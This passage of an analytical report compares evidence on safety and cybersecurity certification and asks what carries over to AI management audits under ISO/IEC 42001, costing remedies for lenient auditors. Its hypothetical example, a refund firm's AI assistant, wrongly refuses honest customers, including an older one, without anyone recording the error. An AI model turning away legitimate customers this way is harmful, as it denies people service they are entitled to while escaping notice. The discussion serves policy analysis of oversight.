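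Other studies of safety management have produced conflicting results. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety and profitability improved at 211 certified US manufacturers, particularly where operations were complex and closely linked. A study of six companies in Iran, covering a combined 66 years, found that injury rates were no lower in the years when the companies were certified. Six companies are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that the American average doesn't apply everywhere. In 2007, Lynda Robson and colleagues rated only one of 13 studies of safety management systems as high quality, and considered the evidence too thin to recommend for or against such systems.

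Process requirements can probably improve results, at least for workplace injuries in the United States. That counts against the view that management standards produce only paperwork. But buyers shouldn't expect too much, since most injuries would still happen after a 20% reduction.

### Cyber Essentials, a certificate for named measures

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, is more prescriptive. To get the certificate, an organisation must have firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on users' access and protection against malware. It must, for example, install critical security updates within 14 days. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire, while at the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor tests its systems.

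*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) tested whether measures of this kind would block attacks on typical small-business networks. The measures fully or partly prevented nearly all the attacks on 200 known vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the measures work when organisations install them properly, but it doesn't show how many certified organisations have done so.

The UK government also says that organisations with these measures make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This figure is hard to interpret because organisations that choose to get certified are probably more careful in other ways too. If Viswanathan and colleagues had simply compared injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces, they would have overstated the effect of certification for the same reason.

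Prescribing techniques suits this field because many attacks on small organisations use a few well-known methods. A standard could also prescribe some safeguards for AI agents. For example, it could require the refund firm to cap payments in software outside the model, and an assessor could test the cap in minutes. But the standard couldn't yet prescribe a measure that reliably stops the assistant from refusing honest customers.

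### What carries over to AI

The evidence on auditors applies to AI management standards better than the evidence on outcomes does. Certifiers of AI management depend on their clients' fees, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did, and little about AI would protect them from the pressure to please those clients. They may even have more room to be lenient, because someone else can check a pollution reading, whereas two honest auditors could disagree about whether the refund firm's risk assessment is adequate.

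The 20% reduction in injuries is a weaker guide. An injured worker usually notices the injury, colleagues may see it happen, and the employer often pays for it. US law requires employers with more than ten workers to record injuries, except in some low-risk industries. When the refund assistant wrongly turns away an older customer, the customer may blame the shop's policy and give up, the firm loses nothing, and nobody records the error. A management system works by correcting problems that people notice, so it may do much less about harms like this.

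Certification is also hard to evaluate when the harms it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose it prevents 20% of serious AI incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 incidents at uncertified firms and 280 at an equal number of certified ones. If factories averaged five injuries a year, 70 factories in each group would be enough for a one-year study. If a typical firm has one serious AI incident every 20 years, each group would need 7,000 firms for a year, or 1,400 for five years. The real numbers would be higher, because firms differ in many other ways.

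It will therefore be years before anyone can study ISO/IEC 42001 as thoroughly as OHSAS 18001. Viswanathan and colleagues had data from 1995 to 2016, while accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024. Researchers could start sooner with common errors such as wrongful refunds. The refund firm alone has about 200 a month, so the difficulty would be getting firms to count them the same way and share the figures.

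Such a study would also need to find errors independently of firms' own reports. A certified firm that looks harder for incidents will probably report more of them, and could seem more dangerous than a competitor that never looks. An outside team could avoid this problem by sending the same false and valid claims to certified and uncertified assistants.

### Remedies and what they would cost

The Gujarat reform could work for AI management audits with some changes. These rough estimates assume that the refund firm pays €10,500 for a full certification audit of seven days, at €1,500 a day:

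| Remedy | How it would work | Extra cost to the refund firm in a year with a full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An accreditation body draws a qualified certifier for each three-year cycle | €500 (one extra day every three years to get to know the firm) |
| Pooled fees | Firms pay into a fund, which pays certifiers a fixed rate | €500 (about 5% for administration) |
| Repeat audits | A second team redoes two days' work in a random 20% of audits | €600 |
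| Oversight body | A body with a budget of €600,000 a year inspects certifiers and can fine them | €600 with 1,000 certified firms, €6,000 with 100 |

All four together would add €2,200, or about a fifth of the audit fee, if there were 1,000 certified firms. With only 100, they would add €7,600, so a young market might have to start with the cheaper ones.

Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but the draw should include only certifiers with relevant experience, because one that knows nothing about language models would be a poor choice for the refund firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields, where learning about a client takes time. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so if one accreditation body introduced random assignment, firms could choose certifiers approved by a less strict one or buy an unaccredited certificate.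 The rule would have to apply across the international agreements between accreditation bodies.

Paying auditors a fixed rate from pooled fees prevents competition from driving the price so low that they skip the measurements, as happened in Gujarat. But if the rate is too low, auditors will still skip work, and if it is too high, the firms overpay. The shops that use the assistant could instead hire the auditor themselves, at about €260 each if 40 shops split the bill. But a shop that refused to contribute would benefit just as much from the audit, so many might refuse.

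A repeat audit should cover matters on which a second team would expect to get the same answer as the first. The second team could draw a fresh sample of refunds, check how long reviewers spent on them and rerun the assessor's false claims. The repeat must also come soon after the first audit, since a model update between the two could explain a different result. In Gujarat, half of the repeat measurements took place within ten days of the audit. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would be riskier here, because they might concentrate on the few things the second team can measure.

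After a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors. The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work and can impose fines. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail, which suggests that oversight changes behaviour. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though, and Congress didn't require them to change auditors periodically, even though three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of doing so.

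For AI, accreditation bodies could do part of this job because they already review certifiers' files and sometimes watch auditors at work. But they too depend on fees, which the certifiers pay. In EU countries a certifier normally has to use the single national body, but in the United States it can choose among several, so the original problem recurs between certifiers and accreditation bodies.

Repeat audits are probably the best remedy to introduce first. Accreditation bodies could require them without changing who hires the certifier, and the repeat audits would provide the first figures on how often AI auditors miss something important. Accreditation bodies should publish these figures for each certifier by name. Although a firm could use them to find an easy audit, its customers could also see them and ask why it chose that certifier.
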